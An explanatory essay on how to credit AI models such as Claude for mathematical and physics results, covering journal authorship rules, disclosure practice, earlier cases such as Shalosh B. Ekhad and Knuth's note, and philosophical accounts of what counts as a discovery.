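- **A statement of contributions** sets out who did what, without making everyone it names responsible for the whole.
- **An acknowledgement** thanks people for help that falls short of authorship.
- **Priority** is recognition for having reached a result first. It depends on dates and public records, so it can go to someone the paper never mentions.

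*Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, part of the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), advises journals to ask for written permission from everyone an author thanks, because a name in the acknowledgements may suggest that the person endorses the findings.

### Where Claude appears in the paper

The preprint's byline lists Parisi and Zamponi. Claude appears in the last sentence of the abstract, which gives both model versions, and in the account of how the two physicists obtained the proof. In the acknowledgements, Parisi and Zamponi thank only Charbonneau, Kurchan and Urbani, "for previous collaboration on which this work is based". The transcript is item 14 in the reference list.

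The abstract is the most visible of these places, because databases show it beneath the authors' names. It is also where Parisi and Zamponi give Claude the least credit. They write that they obtained the proof "through interaction with Claude", but a page later they credit Opus 4.7 with deriving nearly all of it. Someone who reads only the abstract will probably picture a more even collaboration.

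Journalists gave credit more freely. Avico described a "trio" of Parisi, Zamponi and Claude. Lee's headline called the result Claude's solution. Physics World described the model as helping a Nobel laureate, and printed a photograph of the 2014 paper's five authors. A reporter can count Claude as a member of the team without deciding who must correct the paper if it is wrong, which a journal has to decide before it prints the authors' names.

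### What the rules require

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals and publishers. On 13 February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, COPE (2023) stated that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. It added that, as "non-legal entities", they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. The American Mathematical Society has adopted the statement and reprints it in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

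The ICMJE's criteria are more detailed, and IOP Publishing's *Author roles and responsibilities* applies them to physics. IOP publishes the journal in which the jamming paper appeared. To be an author, a person must meet all four criteria:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to its data or analysis;
2. drafting the work or revising it critically;
3. final approval of the published version;
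4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

Claude meets the first criterion on any reasonable reading, and it meets the second because it wrote the draft. For the third, a user could ask Claude to approve the final version and it could write that it did, but this would mean little unless a refusal could have stopped publication. Claude does not meet the fourth. Parisi and Zamponi meet all four, since they chose the problem, supplied part of the theory, revised the draft and put their names to it. The criteria do not require an author to have had the paper's main idea.

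In January 2026, the ICMJE made its position on AI more explicit in a new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* (ICMJE, 2026). The section also makes people responsible for citing sources that an AI tool has used without attribution. IOP Publishing's *Generative AI Tools* does not explicitly bar an AI from authorship, but the fourth criterion has the same effect.

| Body | Date | On AI as an author | On disclosure |
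|---|---|---|---|
| COPE | February 2023 | AI tools "cannot be listed as an author of a paper" | name the tool and its use in the methods section |
| arXiv, the preprint server | 2023 | AI language tools "should not be listed as an author" | report any significant use |
| ICMJE | new AI section, January 2026 | authors "should not list or cite AI" as an author | name the tool and its purpose |
| IOP Publishing | undated, online in November 2026 | AI tools "cannot be legally accountable for published work" | separate statement in the acknowledgements |

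IOP wants the statement to name the tool, describe its use and explain how far the authors checked its output. When AI has contributed to the research itself, authors must also describe this in the main text. The jamming preprint contains this information, but not in its acknowledgements. A preprint does not have to follow a journal's layout.

The penalties fall on the human authors. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that in May 2026 arXiv announced an immediate one-year ban for authors whose papers contain references invented by an AI. COPE's later retraction guidelines, summarised in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, include undisclosed use of AI among the grounds for retracting a paper. If Parisi and Zamponi had concealed Claude's part, a journal could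 have retracted their paper even though the proof was correct.

### Answering for a paper

The argument behind these rules has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An author must be able to answer for the paper. This includes declaring conflicts of interest, looking into doubts, correcting errors and accepting the consequences of carelessness.
2. A language model cannot do these things.
3. Therefore, a language model cannot be an author.

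The first premise asks for more than answering questions, which Claude can do at any hour. The conversation that produced the proof is over, so if a reader finds an error next year, no copy of Claude will notice the complaint, reopen the calculation and write to the journal. A one-year ban from arXiv would also make no difference to Claude, though it would be serious for Parisi or Zamponi.

The second premise is true of current models, though partly for legal reasons that could change. Companies are legal persons, and a legislature could in principle give an AI system a similar status. The system would still need something to lose and a way to act on its own behalf after publication. Anthropic could offer to answer in Claude's place, but then Anthropic would be the accountable party.

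The first premise is easier to dispute, because publishers already make an exception to it. Under IOP Publishing's rules, someone who dies before submission can still be a co-author if they made a significant intellectual contribution and a relative or legal representative consents. A dead physicist cannot approve the final text or investigate a complaint, but the publisher accepts this because the surviving authors can do both. A supporter of AI authorship could argue that Parisi and Zamponi can answer for Claude in the same way.

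A physicist who dies could have taken responsibility while alive, and the exception for deceased authors keeps the timing of their death from depriving them of recognition they had earned. Claude could never have taken responsibility, and it has no career that a missing credit could damage. The exception therefore does not oblige anyone to name Claude as an author, but it does show that publishers will separate credit from responsibility when they see a reason to.

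The ICMJE's rules begin with the statement that authorship "confers credit and has important academic, social, and financial implications". If only people who can answer for a paper may be its authors, and authors receive the credit, then the people who vouch for a machine's idea get the credit for it. Readers can no longer tell from the byline who had the idea. This hardly matters for a Nobel laureate, but a hiring committee that sees a similar paper on a doctoral student's publication list could badly misjudge what the student can do.

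This objection is correct about credit but does not refute the argument about responsibility. Long before language models, bylines were an unreliable guide to who had the idea. The ICMJE concedes that authorship does not show what a person contributed, which is why it encourages journals to publish contributions separately. In 1997, Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* that papers should replace authors with contributors, who did the work, and guarantors, who answer for it. Under their scheme, the jamming paper could list Claude among the contributors and the two physicists as guarantors.

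IOP recommends a milder version, CRediT, which is a standard vocabulary of fourteen roles. For the jamming paper, "software" and "writing – original draft" would go to Claude, and "validation" to the physicists. "Conceptualization" would be harder to assign because it covers both ideas and research goals. Claude had the idea of the test function, but the goal dated from 2014. Readers would learn more from two plain sentences about who did what than from the labels.

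### Shalosh B. Ekhad and the fifth collaborator

Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, has listed his computer as a co-author since the late 1980s to make the point that computers should get credit for what they do. He calls it Shalosh B. Ekhad, after the AT&T 3B1 he used at the time; "shalosh" and "ekhad" are Hebrew for "three" and "one". In 1990, the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory* printed a very short proof of Dixon's theorem, an identity about sums of binomial coefficients, with Ekhad as the sole author.

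Many of Ekhad's proofs use a method that Zeilberger developed with Herbert Wilf. Suppose F(n, k) is an expression whose sum over all k seems to be the same for every n. The computer searches for a second expression, G, such that

F(n + 1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k + 1) − G(n, k).

Summing this over all k cancels neighbouring terms on the right, so the sum of F does not change with n. For example, take F = C(n, k)/2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Then G = −C(n, k − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹ works, which proves that the numbers C(n, k) always add up to 2ⁿ. Finding G can be hard, but a reader can check it in a minute. The same is true of the test function f(1 − f).

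Ekhad's record is the best evidence that listing a machine as an author need not weaken accountability, because everyone knew that Zeilberger answered for the papers. But Zeilberger also wrote the programs, so credit given to Ekhad went back to him. The case for naming Claude is stronger because Parisi and Zamponi did not build Claude and cannot treat the test function as an indirect product of their own programming.

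The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes a more recent example. Four physicists, Andrew Strominger, Alexandru Lupsasca, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara, were studying gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. They wanted to show that a certain amplitude, a quantity that gives the probability of a collision's outcome, is nonzero, although physicists had sometimes presumed it to be zero. Guevara had derived an extremely complicated expression that the group could not simplify. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the solution by hand.

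The newspaper calls ChatGPT a "powerful fifth collaborator", and Strominger said that for a moment he felt he was working with a creative person. But ChatGPT was not an author. The fifth author was Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president who leads the company's science programme. The article does not describe Weil's contribution to the calculation. He may have done a good deal, but running the programme would not by itself qualify him for authorship under the ICMJE's criteria. The byline includes an executive at the model's developer but gives no indication that a model proposed the formula.

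The case for naming an AI as an author is most persuasive here. Most people who come across a paper see little more than its title and authors, so leaving out whoever supplied the central idea misleads them. The human co-authors can answer for the work, as Zeilberger did, and naming the AI prevents them from quietly taking credit for its part.

A prominent statement of contributions would achieve nearly all of this without giving a model duties it cannot carry out. It would also keep product names out of bylines. Claude and ChatGPT, unlike Ekhad, are products, and their names in thousands of bylines would be valuable advertising. The models could not declare the commercial interest behind it. The jamming paper comes close to this solution because its abstract appears with the byline. It would have come closer if the abstract had said that Claude found the central step.

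### Credit in a title

Donald Knuth credited Claude in the title of his note *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) but listed himself as the sole author. The note describes a problem about a grid of m × m × m points. From every point, one arrow leads a single step in each of the grid's three directions, wrapping around to the opposite side at the edges. The task is to divide all the arrows into three closed tours that each visit every point exactly once.

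Knuth had solved the case m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by experiment for m from 4 to 16. Stappers then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6. After about an hour and 31 recorded attempts, Claude produced a program that worked for every odd m it tried, and Stappers tested it for all odd m up to 101. Knuth wrote the proof that it always works. He also defined a class of "Claude-like" solutions and showed that exactly 760 of them are valid for every odd m greater than 1.

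Mathematicians have long named results after people who did not write the paper. This kind of credit suits a model because it carries no duties. Knuth remained responsible for the proof, and his text records what Claude, Stappers and several later contributors did. His paper's title is less fair than the text because it omits Stappers, who had the idea of asking Claude and repeatedly had to remind it to document its progress. "Claude" is also the name of many models besides Opus 4.6. Physicists could still adopt the practice for jamming by calling f(1 − f) Claude's test function.

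The note also contains a harder case for the authorship rules. Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, asked GPT-5.4 Pro to prove that a construction for even m works. The model produced a 14-page paper, which Ho told Knuth he did not have to edit. A person who neither drafts a paper nor reviews it critically fails the ICMJE's second criterion, and the model fails the fourth, which requires accountability for the work. Under these rules, such a paper has no author until somebody reviews it critically and agrees to answer for it.

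### What mathematicians have asked for

On 2 June 2026, the day the jamming preprint appeared, a group of mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). It grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay that comments on its 23 recommendations, calls the declaration "an excellent starting point".

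The working group asks mathematicians to include a section in their papers disclosing the tools they used. It holds human authors solely responsible for correct arguments and complete citations. Its recommendation on authorship goes further than COPE's or the ICMJE's, saying that credit as well as responsibility belongs to humans and "should not be given to automated systems", because AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result".

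That reason supports a duty to cite people, but it is much weaker support for crediting a particular step to whoever was using the model. Strangers to Parisi and Zamponi did most of the work that went into Claude's mathematical training. If the test function is the result of collective work, a byline with two names leaves most of the contributors uncredited. Human mathematicians also learn nearly everything from others, yet their colleagues still credit them with new ideas.

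Read strictly, the recommendation conflicts with the demand for disclosure. Parisi and Zamponi credit an automated system in their sentence about Opus 4.7 deriving the proof, and an honest account of the work could hardly avoid doing so. One can reconcile the two by distinguishing between describing what a model did and awarding academic recognition. Papers would still report which ideas came from a machine, while hiring committees and prize juries would reserve recognition for people.

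In its July 2026 *Riflessioni sull'Intelligenza Artificiale e il suo impatto sulla comunità matematica italiana* ("Reflections on artificial intelligence and its impact on the Italian mathematical community"), the Italian Mathematical Union observes that evaluators have no shared criteria for how much weight to give to the use of AI. In many settings, Italian academics already have to declare whether co-authors contributed equally. The union suggests working out which uses of AI they should declare in a similar way.

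The union recognises that even full disclosure of what the AI did does not measure a candidate's originality, independence and intuition, which a committee must judge along with the correctness of the results. It compares this to judging someone who worked with a supervisor or co-author, but stresses that an AI is very different from either. It recommends talking to candidates directly, where appropriate, to find out how well they understand the results and what they contributed themselves.

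This proposal handles the doctoral student's case better than any change to the byline could. A committee could quickly tell whether a candidate understood the jamming proof by discussing why the maximum principle fails for the lower bound. To establish who first thought of f(1 − f), the committee would also need a record of the work, since a candidate can learn an argument thoroughly after a model has found it.

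Others want to go beyond disclosure. *AI and Mathematical Research*, a position paper by the mathematicians Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), sets out nine principles, one of which is that the field must rethink authorship and scientific recognition.

### Publishing the conversation

Parisi and Zamponi's transcript is far more detailed than the disclosures most journals ask for, which can be a single sentence naming a tool and its purpose. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently make detailed disclosure compulsory. He opens the essay with his own disclosure, in which he lists the tasks he used GPT-5.6 Sol for, including searching for legal precedents and help remembering words, and states that he did all the writing himself.

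Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, explains why a list of tasks is not enough. He wants authors to publish the exact prompts, the model version and any software that guided the model. Otherwise, he warns, people could keep their prompting methods secret, as sixteenth-century mathematicians did with their solutions of the cubic equation. He concedes that the same prompt will not always produce the same answer. Chemists' results vary too, but they still describe their apparatus so that others can repeat an experiment several times and compare the results.

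By this standard, the jamming paper did better than some more famous results. When OpenAI announced the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, it released the model's working but did not disclose the prompt or the exact model version. For the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks that a model settled in July 2026, the company published the full two-page prompt and a Lean version of the proof, but again did not identify the model. Parisi and Zamponi named both models and published every prompt, but they did not meet Boldt's other main demand, a formal version that a computer can check.

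Unlike a byline or a list of roles, the transcript lets readers check the physicists' own summary. They can count and read the hints to judge whether Opus 4.7 needed only "minimal supervision". They can also see what the physicists told the model before it proposed the test function, and compare the wording of the corrections with 36Kr's account.

The deposit records only the exchange with the model, not the whole collaboration. Parisi and Zamponi also discussed the work with each other, and the prompts do not show which of them thought of each one or what they considered but decided not to type. Readers depend on their assurance that the deposit is complete. Claude's replies may leave out part of how it reached an answer, and they cannot show which books or papers in the training data contributed to a step.

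The transcript is a good substitute for naming Claude as an author, for anyone willing to read it. Responsibility stays with two people who can bear it, and the evidence about who had which idea is public. But few people will read 40 prompts and their answers, and search engines, citation counts and funding forms will still record a paper by Parisi and Zamponi. A short statement of contributions, citing the transcript as evidence, would reach many more readers than the transcript alone.

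### Who else has a claim

The 2026 proof would have been impossible without the theory that Charbonneau, Kurchan and Urbani helped to build. By the usual conventions, this entitles them to citation, and the paper both cites and thanks them. It does not entitle them to authorship of a later paper that they neither drafted nor approved. The ICMJE warns against denying colleagues authorship by keeping them out of the writing, but this applies to people who contributed to the new work itself. The author list cannot settle their part in the discovery, which is a question of priority.

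Anthropic's claim is different because it built the system that found the test function, much as an instrument maker builds a telescope. Astronomers do not usually make the manufacturer a co-author, although in some large physics collaborations the people who build a detector sign the papers that use it. IOP allows for such customs. The case for authorship is weaker here because Anthropic built Claude for general use and sold access to it, and nobody at the company needed to know about jamming. Naming the model in the abstract gives Anthropic appropriate recognition.

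The most diffuse claim to credit belongs to the people whose mathematics Claude learned from. No particular writer deserves a citation for a common technique, such as multiplying an equation by a test function, and a physicist who had learned the technique from a textbook would not have given one. The case for citing a specific result is stronger. The Harvard Gazette reports that Lupsasca once asked ChatGPT for help with an equation describing magnetic fields around pulsars, and the model solved it in 11 minutes using an identity from an obscure Norwegian mathematical journal of the 1950s. Whoever published that identity has a clear right to a citation in any paper that relies on it.

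Such debts are easy to miss, since a model may use an idea without indicating its source, and the user may not know the literature well enough to notice. The Leiden working group therefore asks authors to search for the sources behind an AI's result and to state when they cannot identify them. Parisi and Zamponi cite textbooks for the maximum principle and the original papers on the Fisher-KPP equation, but they cite nothing for the choice of f(1 − f) and do not discuss whether it has a precedent.

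Even an expert can overlook a source. Knuth missed a relevant 2025 paper until Keston Aquino-Michaels, who had worked on the problem with GPT and Claude, found it. Formal verification cannot reveal such an omission, because a proof checker tests whether each step follows, not who thought of it first.

Parisi and Zamponi were in a good position to give credit, because they had written much of the earlier work themselves. But their reference list does not include the 2017 perceptron paper by Silvio Franz and colleagues, which they both co-authored and which contains an equivalent relation. Franz, its first author, appears in neither the references nor the acknowledgements.

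## What was discovered, and by whom

The missing reference raises a question about what Claude discovered, as well as one of courtesy to Franz. In the 2017 paper, Franz and colleagues gave what they called "an independent proof" of a relation equivalent to a + b = 1. If the identity already had a proof, what Claude discovered nine years later depends on whether "discovery" means the fact that a and b add up to 1, the reason they do, or a proof. People who use the word for all three will easily misunderstand each other. Il Foglio introduced Bucci's column by remarking that the jamming case reopens the debate on what "discovery" means in mathematics.

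### That, why and proof

Someone discovers *that* a statement is true by finding enough evidence to justify believing it, *why* it is true by finding the reason, and a *proof* by finding an argument that establishes it from accepted premises. These discoveries can be centuries apart. Babylonian scribes used the rule for the sides of a right-angled triangle more than a thousand years before Euclid wrote down a proof.

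In 2014 the five physicists discovered that a + b = 1. They had five digits of evidence, no reason and no proof.

Wyart's place is less obvious, because he published his bound before a and b existed. His relation for marginally stable packings, α = 1/(2 + θ), nevertheless contains the identity. With the 2014 formulas for α and θ, and c = 2b − 1, it becomes

(b − a)(1 − a − b) = 0.

If a were equal to b, α would be 1, and a sphere would have infinitely many neighbours within any small distance. So a + b must be 1. In 2012, Wyart's premise gave a mechanical reason for this identity, two years before anyone could write the identity down. This was not a proof, because the premise that packings sit exactly on the edge of stability was an assumption.

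The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn studied discoveries that come in pieces like this. In a short 1962 paper in *Science*, *The Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery*, he argued that a discovery requires someone to notice that a thing exists and someone to understand what it is. The paper was the basis for a chapter of his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, published the same year.

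Kuhn's main example was oxygen. Joseph Priestley produced the gas in 1774 by heating red mercuric oxide. He took it for nitrous oxide, and a year later for air that had lost some of its phlogiston, the supposed principle of combustion. Antoine Lavoisier concluded in 1777 that it was a distinct gas, but he thought it combined a "principle of acidity" with caloric, a supposed substance of heat. Kuhn credited neither man with the discovery, which he dated to some time between 1774 and 1777, or shortly afterwards.

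As Schindler explains in *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery*, the two parts of a discovery, observation and understanding, can come in either order. When the observation comes first, as with oxygen, understanding it takes time and often several people, so nobody can fix an exact date and priority disputes have no answer. When the understanding comes first, the discovery has a date and few people argue about it. Kuhn called such discoveries an "occasion only for congratulations, not for surprise". For example, theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists at CERN found it in 2012.

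Carl Anderson found the positron in 1932 with little guidance from theory, while Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini found it by way of Dirac's equation, which predicted it. Similarly, the five physicists saw the jamming identity as a surprising number that needed an explanation, while for someone who started from Wyart's argument, the 2014 digits confirmed a prediction.

Kuhn took his examples from the natural sciences and left out mathematics, as Schindler notes in *Scientific Discovery* (2015). Kuhn's scheme fits the identity a + b = 1 if, in mathematics, knowing why a result is true replaces knowing what has been found. Priestley did not know what he had in his flask, whereas the physicists in 2014 understood what the identity stated but did not know why it was true.

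With that change, the discovery of the identity looks much like that of oxygen. It began with Wyart in 2012 and ended with the proof in 2026, and no single person was responsible for all of it. The proof on its own looks more like the discovery of the Higgs boson. The physicists knew exactly what they wanted to prove and were confident that it was true, but the simplicity of the argument surprised them.

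### Finding an idea and justifying it

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made a different distinction in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He separated how a person arrives at an idea, which he called the context of discovery, from whether there are good reasons to accept it, which he called the context of justification. He considered the first a matter for psychology and the second a matter for logic. His example was the difference between how a thinker finds a theorem and how the same thinker later presents it to the public.

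Reichenbach distinguished how an idea is discovered from how it is justified. In the jamming proof, the relation c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K is correct whether f(1 − f) came from a physicist, a language model or a misprint, but credit depends only on where the idea came from.

People had the hunch behind the jamming proof in 2014, from a column of digits, and Claude contributed most of the justification. The case therefore doesn't fit a division of labour in which machines have the hunches and people justify them. A proof belongs to both of Reichenbach's contexts, discovery and justification, because it is a justification that somebody first has to find.

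According to the encyclopedia entry *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn's rejection of this distinction was one of the views that led critics to accuse him of treating science as irrational. The positivity step gives him some support, because the attempt to justify one idea produced the next. Zamponi was checking the argument when, according to 36Kr, he found the sign error, and the repair took the proof from the strip equation to the full flow equation. But Reichenbach was separating two questions rather than two periods of time, and they remain separate even when people answer both in a single conversation.

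### The 2017 derivation

The argument in the 2017 paper concerns the perceptron, the artificial neuron whose strip equations coincide with those of hard spheres. The neuron has N adjustable weights, which form a vector X of fixed length, and it must satisfy M random constraints. Each constraint requires the quantity

h = X·ξ/√N − σ

to be positive, where ξ is a random pattern and σ a fixed threshold, here negative. The neuron jams when there are too many constraints for any choice of weights to satisfy.

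The 2014 theory approached jamming from the side where solutions exist. Franz and colleagues also approached it from the other side, where some constraints must fail. They assigned each failed constraint a penalty of h²/2 and studied the weights with the lowest total penalty. The equivalent for spheres is a packing of soft balls squeezed slightly past jamming, so that neighbours overlap. The average amount by which the constraints fail corresponds to the pressure p.

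The argument depends on a number χ that measures how soft the lowest-cost state is. At a low temperature T, the weights fluctuate around that state with a mean square of order χT. χ grows without limit as the neuron approaches jamming.

Let δ be the squared distance between configurations at a given level of the hierarchy, so that deeper levels have smaller δ. Close to jamming, the distribution has the same three parts as for spheres. The strip has height δ^(−a/κ) and width δ^(1/2), and the force-side peak has width δ^((κ−1)/κ). On the jammed side, this pattern has to stop at some crossover δ*, below which the distribution hardly changes.

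Franz and colleagues related δ* to χ in two ways:

1. In the strip, the pattern stops where χ times the height times the width is of order 1. This gives χ ~ δ*^(a/κ − 1/2).
2. On the force side, the failures have the spread of the peak at δ*, reduced by a factor χ, so p ~ δ*^((κ−1)/κ)/χ. A separate calculation shows that p is proportional to 1/χ². Together these give χ ~ δ*^((1−κ)/κ).

Both formulas describe the same crossover, so the powers must agree:

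a/κ − 1/2 = (1 − κ)/κ, which gives a = 1 − κ/2.

Since b = κ/2, this is a + b = 1.

The law p ∝ 1/χ² comes from an appendix in which Franz and colleagues let the length of X vary and introduce a multiplier μ, which acts as the force needed to hold the length at its prescribed value. Integrating a total derivative shows that, at zero temperature, μ is proportional to the average of h² + σh over the failed constraints. A replica calculation gives μ = 1/χ². Close to jamming, the failures are small, so the h² term is negligible and p must vary as 1/χ².

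The replica calculation uses the marginal-stability condition at the deepest level of the hierarchy, so the 2017 argument and the 2026 proof share their most important premise. They also reach the identity through the same equation. Multiplying the equation for the powers by κ gives a − b = −c, which is the balance between the weight of the borderline region and the spheres' room to move. The physicists were already close to the reason for the identity in 2017, though they presented the identity as a consequence of how the pressure vanishes.

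### Was the identity still unproved?

The 2017 argument is weakest at the crossover. Franz and colleagues follow a ratio through the hierarchy that equals 0.5/δ if the deep-level solution is extended up past δ*, but (κ − 1)/κ divided by δ, or about 0.29/δ, in the jamming solution. Both scale as 1/δ, but their coefficients differ, so joining the two solutions smoothly requires a third, which nobody has worked out. The exponents depend only on the powers, and physicists often make such matching arguments. The relation α = a/b in the 2014 theory comes from the same kind of argument. The 2017 analysis also implies that the number of contacts beyond the minimum grows as the square root of the pressure, which agrees with simulations of soft spheres.

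The two models share the strip equations and the marginal-stability condition, so a proof that a = 1 − κ/2 for the neuron also holds for spheres, provided the equations have only one relevant solution.

The identity has had a derivation by the ordinary standards of theoretical physics since 2017. The 2026 preprint gives the first one that works directly from the equations defining the exponents.

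Parisi and Zamponi write in their abstract that the identity "could not be proven", which is accurate about 2014. Press descriptions go further. Zamponi told Live Science that he and his colleagues had "never been able to mathematically prove the relation". A mathematician could defend that statement by saying that a matching argument isn't a mathematical proof, but would also have reservations about the 2026 paper, which assumes the strip without proof. The difference in rigor between the two papers is one of degree, and readers of the preprint could have judged it for themselves if the preprint had cited the earlier paper.

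| Work | That a + b = 1 | Why | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyart, 2012 | follows if packings are marginally stable | opening a weak contact must not destabilise the packing | none, since marginal stability is assumed |
| 2014 theory | seen to five digits | none | none |
| Franz and colleagues, 2017 | already known | ties the identity to the pressure of the jammed state | by matching two approximate solutions |
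| Parisi and Zamponi, 2026 | already known | ties the identity to D = 2N inside the strip | directly from the strip equations |

The 2026 proof is still a substantial advance. Its central relation holds for every c, whereas the 2017 argument applies only at the physical value of c. The 2026 proof also doesn't require the jammed side or the crossover.

### What a discoverer must be

Four conditions come up in arguments about who discovered something: the result must be new, it must be right, the discoverer must recognise it, and, on some accounts, the discoverer must have been looking for it. Applying them leads to different answers for Claude, for Parisi, and for the physicists and Claude together.

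In her work on creativity, the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between ideas that are new to the person and ideas that are new in history. Only the second kind earns priority. Claude chose f(1 − f) for this equation, and that choice appears to be new in history. Everyone in the conversation already knew the identity itself. Parisi had known the flow equation for twelve years, but his reported suggestion of going back to it was new as a way of bounding f.

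**Success** is part of the meaning of "discover", since an argument has to work before anyone can be said to have discovered a proof. Claude's algebraic core succeeded immediately, but its first complete argument did not. Schindler raises a similar difficulty about Kuhn, who required the discoverer to have a correct conception but never explained how correct it had to be. J. J. Thomson gets credit for discovering the electron although he did not know that electrons behave like waves. This leniency only partly applies to proofs, because an error in a necessary step leaves the theorem unproved, while Thomson's ignorance had no effect on whether electrons exist. Claude therefore meets this condition for the core but not for the whole proof, and Parisi, on his own, meets it for neither.

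**Recognition** excludes people who encounter something without realizing they have found it. Johann Hittorf observed cathode rays, which consist of electrons, in 1869, but he did not discover the electron. Other physicists had unknowingly produced X-rays before Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a screen glowing near his apparatus in 1895.

Claude did better than Hittorf, because its output identified what the test function had achieved. It presented the calculation as a proof of a + b = 1 and used the marginal-stability condition to finish it. But it presented the mistaken bound on f with the same assurance. Recognising a success also requires telling it apart from a failure, and the physicists did this when they separated the sound part of the output from the unsound part.

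**Aim** is the easiest condition to dispute. Röntgen found X-rays by accident while studying cathode rays, so a discoverer need not have been looking for the result. It also doesn't matter that Claude's goal came from a prompt, since doctoral students often get their problems from a supervisor and keep the credit for solving them. The proof can't show whether Claude had an aim in any richer sense, because that is a question about minds. Parisi certainly had an aim, though for years he was looking for a different kind of proof.

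| Condition | Claude | Parisi | Claude and the physicists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | the test function | a new use for the flow equation, by 36Kr's account | met |
| Success | the algebraic core only | not alone | met, given the 2014 theory |
| Recognition | partial, since it missed its own error | met, with Zamponi's help | met |
| Aim | set by the prompt | held since 2014 | met |

For the complete proof, only the last column meets every condition. Such divided discoveries are not unusual. In 1958 Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff mapped magnetic stripes on the floor of the Pacific, but they considered only the positive ones. Fred Vine, Drummond Matthews and Lawrence Morley explained the whole pattern in 1963 by combining sea-floor spreading with reversals of the Earth's magnetic field. Schindler concludes that nobody discovered the pattern alone, since no one person did both parts.

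Someone could object that a model is the wrong kind of thing to share in a discovery, however well it does on such a list. Zamponi himself described generative AI to Physics World as a "telescope for the mind", and nobody says that Galileo's telescope discovered the moons of Jupiter. The comparison suits Claude's program that reproduced the 2014 digits, because the physicists already knew how to look for that result. It doesn't suit the test function, because the physicists did not know where to look. They asked why a + b = 1, and Claude's answer came with the method already chosen. Claude's output also contained most of the argument for the result, which a telescope cannot provide for what it shows.

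### The pattern-matching objection

A more common objection is that Claude discovered nothing because it only matched patterns in its training data. The objection combines two claims that need different evidence.

One possibility is that Claude copied the step. If an earlier paper had used f(1 − f) on an equivalent equation, Claude would have retrieved the step rather than discovered it, and the credit would belong to whoever wrote that paper. Nobody has identified such a paper. The nearest candidate is the 2017 paper, which may well have been in Claude's training data. It contains the equations and the marginal-stability condition, but it proves the identity without a test function, so copying from it would have produced a different proof.

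The other claim, that Claude recombined familiar material, is very probably true. The product f(1 − f) is one of the most common expressions in statistics and machine learning. It is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability f, and the slope of the logistic curve, which people have used for decades to train neural networks. Claude's training text almost certainly contains it many thousands of times. Once the same product had appeared in the equation for f, it would have been natural for anyone with that background to try it as a test function.

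This is a good account of how the step could have arisen, but a poor reason to deny that it was a discovery. If familiar ingredients disqualified a result, the positivity step and most theorems would not count as discoveries either.

Zamponi's two replies are in slight tension. He concedes that a pure mathematician might have found the proof, which would make the step less difficult but no less new. Three chemists have a claim to discovering oxygen, and it still counts as a discovery. His other reply, that Claude saw a path he and Parisi had missed, shows what Claude contributed relative to two experts. It doesn't rule out copying, because a librarian could also show experts a published argument they had missed.

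A thorough search of the literature on reaction-diffusion equations would do more to settle the matter than either reply. Zamponi seems less certain about the larger question than his answers suggest, since he told Live Science that working with AI forces him to reconsider what he means by reasoning, intuition and creativity.

### The Jacobian counterexample

A result from July 2026 makes the charge of copying much harder to defend. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn n complex numbers into n others. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is locally invertible, meaning that near any given point, no two points map to the same place. The conjecture was that a polynomial map with this property is invertible everywhere.

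This is false for maps in general. The exponential function is locally invertible at every point, yet it takes the same value at z and at z + 2πi. Polynomial maps are much more constrained, and for 87 years nobody found one that was locally invertible everywhere but took the same value at two points.

Then someone put the question to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and the model found a counterexample in three variables. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. With u = 1 + xy and v = 4 + 3xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

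- u³z + y²uv
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²v
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. A reader can check this with fractions. At the second point, for example, u and v are both −1/2, and the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The determinant takes a little longer to confirm by hand, but computer algebra can do it instantly.

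The example also settles every higher dimension. The conjecture is still open for two variables, and for one it is easy to prove.

The three kinds of discovery are clearly distinct in this case. The formulas both show and prove that the conjecture is false, but they give no hint why. Tao says the construction, presented this way, looks like "a massive miracle". All 1,329 of the determinant's possible non-constant coefficients are zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

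After the example was found, someone explained geometrically in a post on X why it works, and Tao reworked the explanation to use as little algebraic geometry as possible. He replaces ordinary three-dimensional complex space with an equivalent curved space inside five dimensions, where the map is easier to understand. He tried to reduce the number of remarkable coincidences in the explanation and admits that a few remain. Il Foglio's headline, in which the AI proves and the mathematician explains, was written about a different result but fits this one far better.

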